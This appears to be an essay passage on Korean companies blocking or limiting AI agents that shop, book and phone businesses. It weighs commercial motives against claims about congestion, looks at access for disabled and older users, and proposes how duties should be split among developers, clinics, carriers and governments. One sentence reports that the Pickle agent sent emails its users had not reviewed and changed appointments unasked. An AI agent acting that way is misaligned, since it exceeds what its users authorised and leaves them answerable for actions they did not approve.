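A company that wants to shut out a rival has an incentive to say it is protecting stability and fairness. Naver and Coupang earn money from search advertising and from data on what shoppers look at, and shopping agents bypass both. Nam (2026), in *Why Naver, Coupang block, Gmarket, SSG embrace AI agent shopping*, reports that people in the industry see this as the main reason Naver and Coupang block agents while Gmarket and SSG.com let some in. For these smaller shops, agents may bring customers who would otherwise start at Naver or Coupang.

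Concern about server load does not obviously explain why the largest platforms are the strictest. SSG.com's policy looks more like an attempt to protect human time. It lets agents place orders, which software can handle, but not contact customer service. Worries about identity could also explain the policy, but either way it restricts the channel where staff are scarce.

Several of the companies that restrict agents are also about to compete with them. Naver and Kakao are preparing their own agents. SK Telecom limits agents' calls to its own customer centre, but *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (Nam, 2026) reports that the company plans an agent that will make calls for its users. The agent will replace an AI service with more than 10 million monthly users, about 17 times as many as Pickle had in November. If one in a hundred asked it to make a call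 on the same day, Korean businesses would get 100,000 extra calls. Approving an agent's maker therefore does not limit the total load.

A commercial motive doesn't prove that a stated reason is false. After Naver blocked Pickle's login, it still let users make purchases through OpenAI's dots. Naver may have judged dots more secure than Pickle, or it may have preferred OpenAI as a partner. According to 박, Pickle has sent emails that users had not reviewed and changed appointments without being asked, so caution about it is reasonable.

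Outsiders could test a company's claim that it restricts agents because of congestion. The company should be able to show how many staff minutes agents use per matter, compared with people. It should try limiting calls before banning agents, and lift the limit when the load drops. Its own agent should face the same limit. If it requires agents to be approved, it should publish the conditions and decide by a fixed date. A company that can do none of this may still have a valid security reason for the restriction, but it should stop citing congestion.

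The government may not be a neutral judge of these explanations. The ministry that brought the companies together also supports the three groups that got access to Korail's API, and the government is giving the groups computing power equivalent to 512 Nvidia B200 chips. A competition authority or a court would be a better place for Pickle to appeal.

### People who rely on an agent

A ban on agents does the most harm to people who can't easily make the call themselves. Someone who is deaf, has a stammer or becomes confused on the phone may need an agent for an errand that another user delegates for convenience. The Korean phone companies' practice of ringing the account holder could still leave a deaf customer with a phone call they can't easily handle.

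Online booking creates similar problems. 한 (2026), in *자식한테 또 부탁하기도 그렇고"…앱 앞에서 막힌 추석 기차표 [낮은 곳의 기록자]*, describes older travellers who struggled to book holiday train tickets through an app and were reluctant to ask their children for help again. An agent could help them, but Korail's rules would require it to come from an approved group. An app-only rule like Musinsa's is another obstacle for people who find phone screens hard to use.

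American law has a useful precedent in relay services, in which an assistant reads a deaf caller's typed words aloud and types back the reply. Rules under the Americans with Disabilities Act require businesses open to the public to respond to relay calls as they do to other calls. The rules don't clearly protect AI agents, because they refer to the relay services set up under that Act. In 2024 the FCC proposed to exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities from some robocall restrictions when they use AI to speak on the phone, which shows that regulators can allow this use without allowing all automated calls.

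An exemption only for disabled users would force people to disclose a disability to every plumber and restaurant. It would also give other users a reason to claim one. A clinic can avoid both problems by accepting any agent with the patient's permission and applying the same limit of one open request per matter. Patients who need longer calls or more open requests could arrange that once, and the clinic could attach the arrangement to their record without telling the agent why.

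When a clinic refuses calls from an agent that breaks the rules, it should keep the patient's original request and offer another way to reach it that the patient can use. A permanent ban on the patient's account, like the one Korail's customers risk, punishes someone who may not know what the agent did.

### Dividing the duties

Each duty should go to whoever can see the problem and has the power to correct it:

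| Who | Duty | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent developers | Limit repeats and calls per errand in code that users can't change; test new versions; fix faults within a week | Repeat calls per matter rise after an update and stay high |
| Channel owners | Remove the advantage of calling again; publish waits; accept any agent with valid permission | Patients with similar needs wait longer if they use a certain agent, or none |
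| Carriers and mail providers | Check which developer a call or message comes from; act on complaints across many channels | Blocked agents return under new numbers, or honest callers can't get through |
| App stores | Remove apps whose agents conceal that they are software | Removed apps return under new names, or rivals of the store's owner face stricter checks |
| Standards bodies | Agree on common formats for permissions, reference numbers and waiting times | Clinics need a different system for each developer |
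| Governments | Protect people who need an assistant; hear appeals against blocks; punish deception | Owners admit their own agents while rivals wait for an answer |

The channel owner should be the first to enforce rules, because an owner such as a clinic can merge duplicate requests and keep patients in order without waiting for developers to agree with each other. A plumber with no booking system depends much more on the limits developers set for their agents. Carriers and governments should step in when the harm affects many channels or when a developer ignores complaints. If they set detailed retry times for every trade, the times would soon be out of date.

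Competition authorities may question developers that agree on limits, since rivals would be agreeing to make their products less persistent. A standards body that publishes its reasons and lets small firms and channel owners take part would make such an agreement easier to defend. The body should set a maximum number of repeats, not a minimum price or a list of approved companies.

The clinic could tell from its own figures whether the arrangement as a whole was failing. Suppose every developer passes its audit, 45 new matters arrive each hour, and the receptionists still settle only 30. If many calls in the log are repeats, the audits are missing something agents do in practice. If few are, calls are probably taking longer, and the limits address the wrong problem.

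The clinic could also get back to settling 45 matters an hour only because it has turned agents away, in which case some patients may have stopped trying. To find out, it would have to contact a sample of the patients whose agents it refused and ask whether they ever got an appointment.
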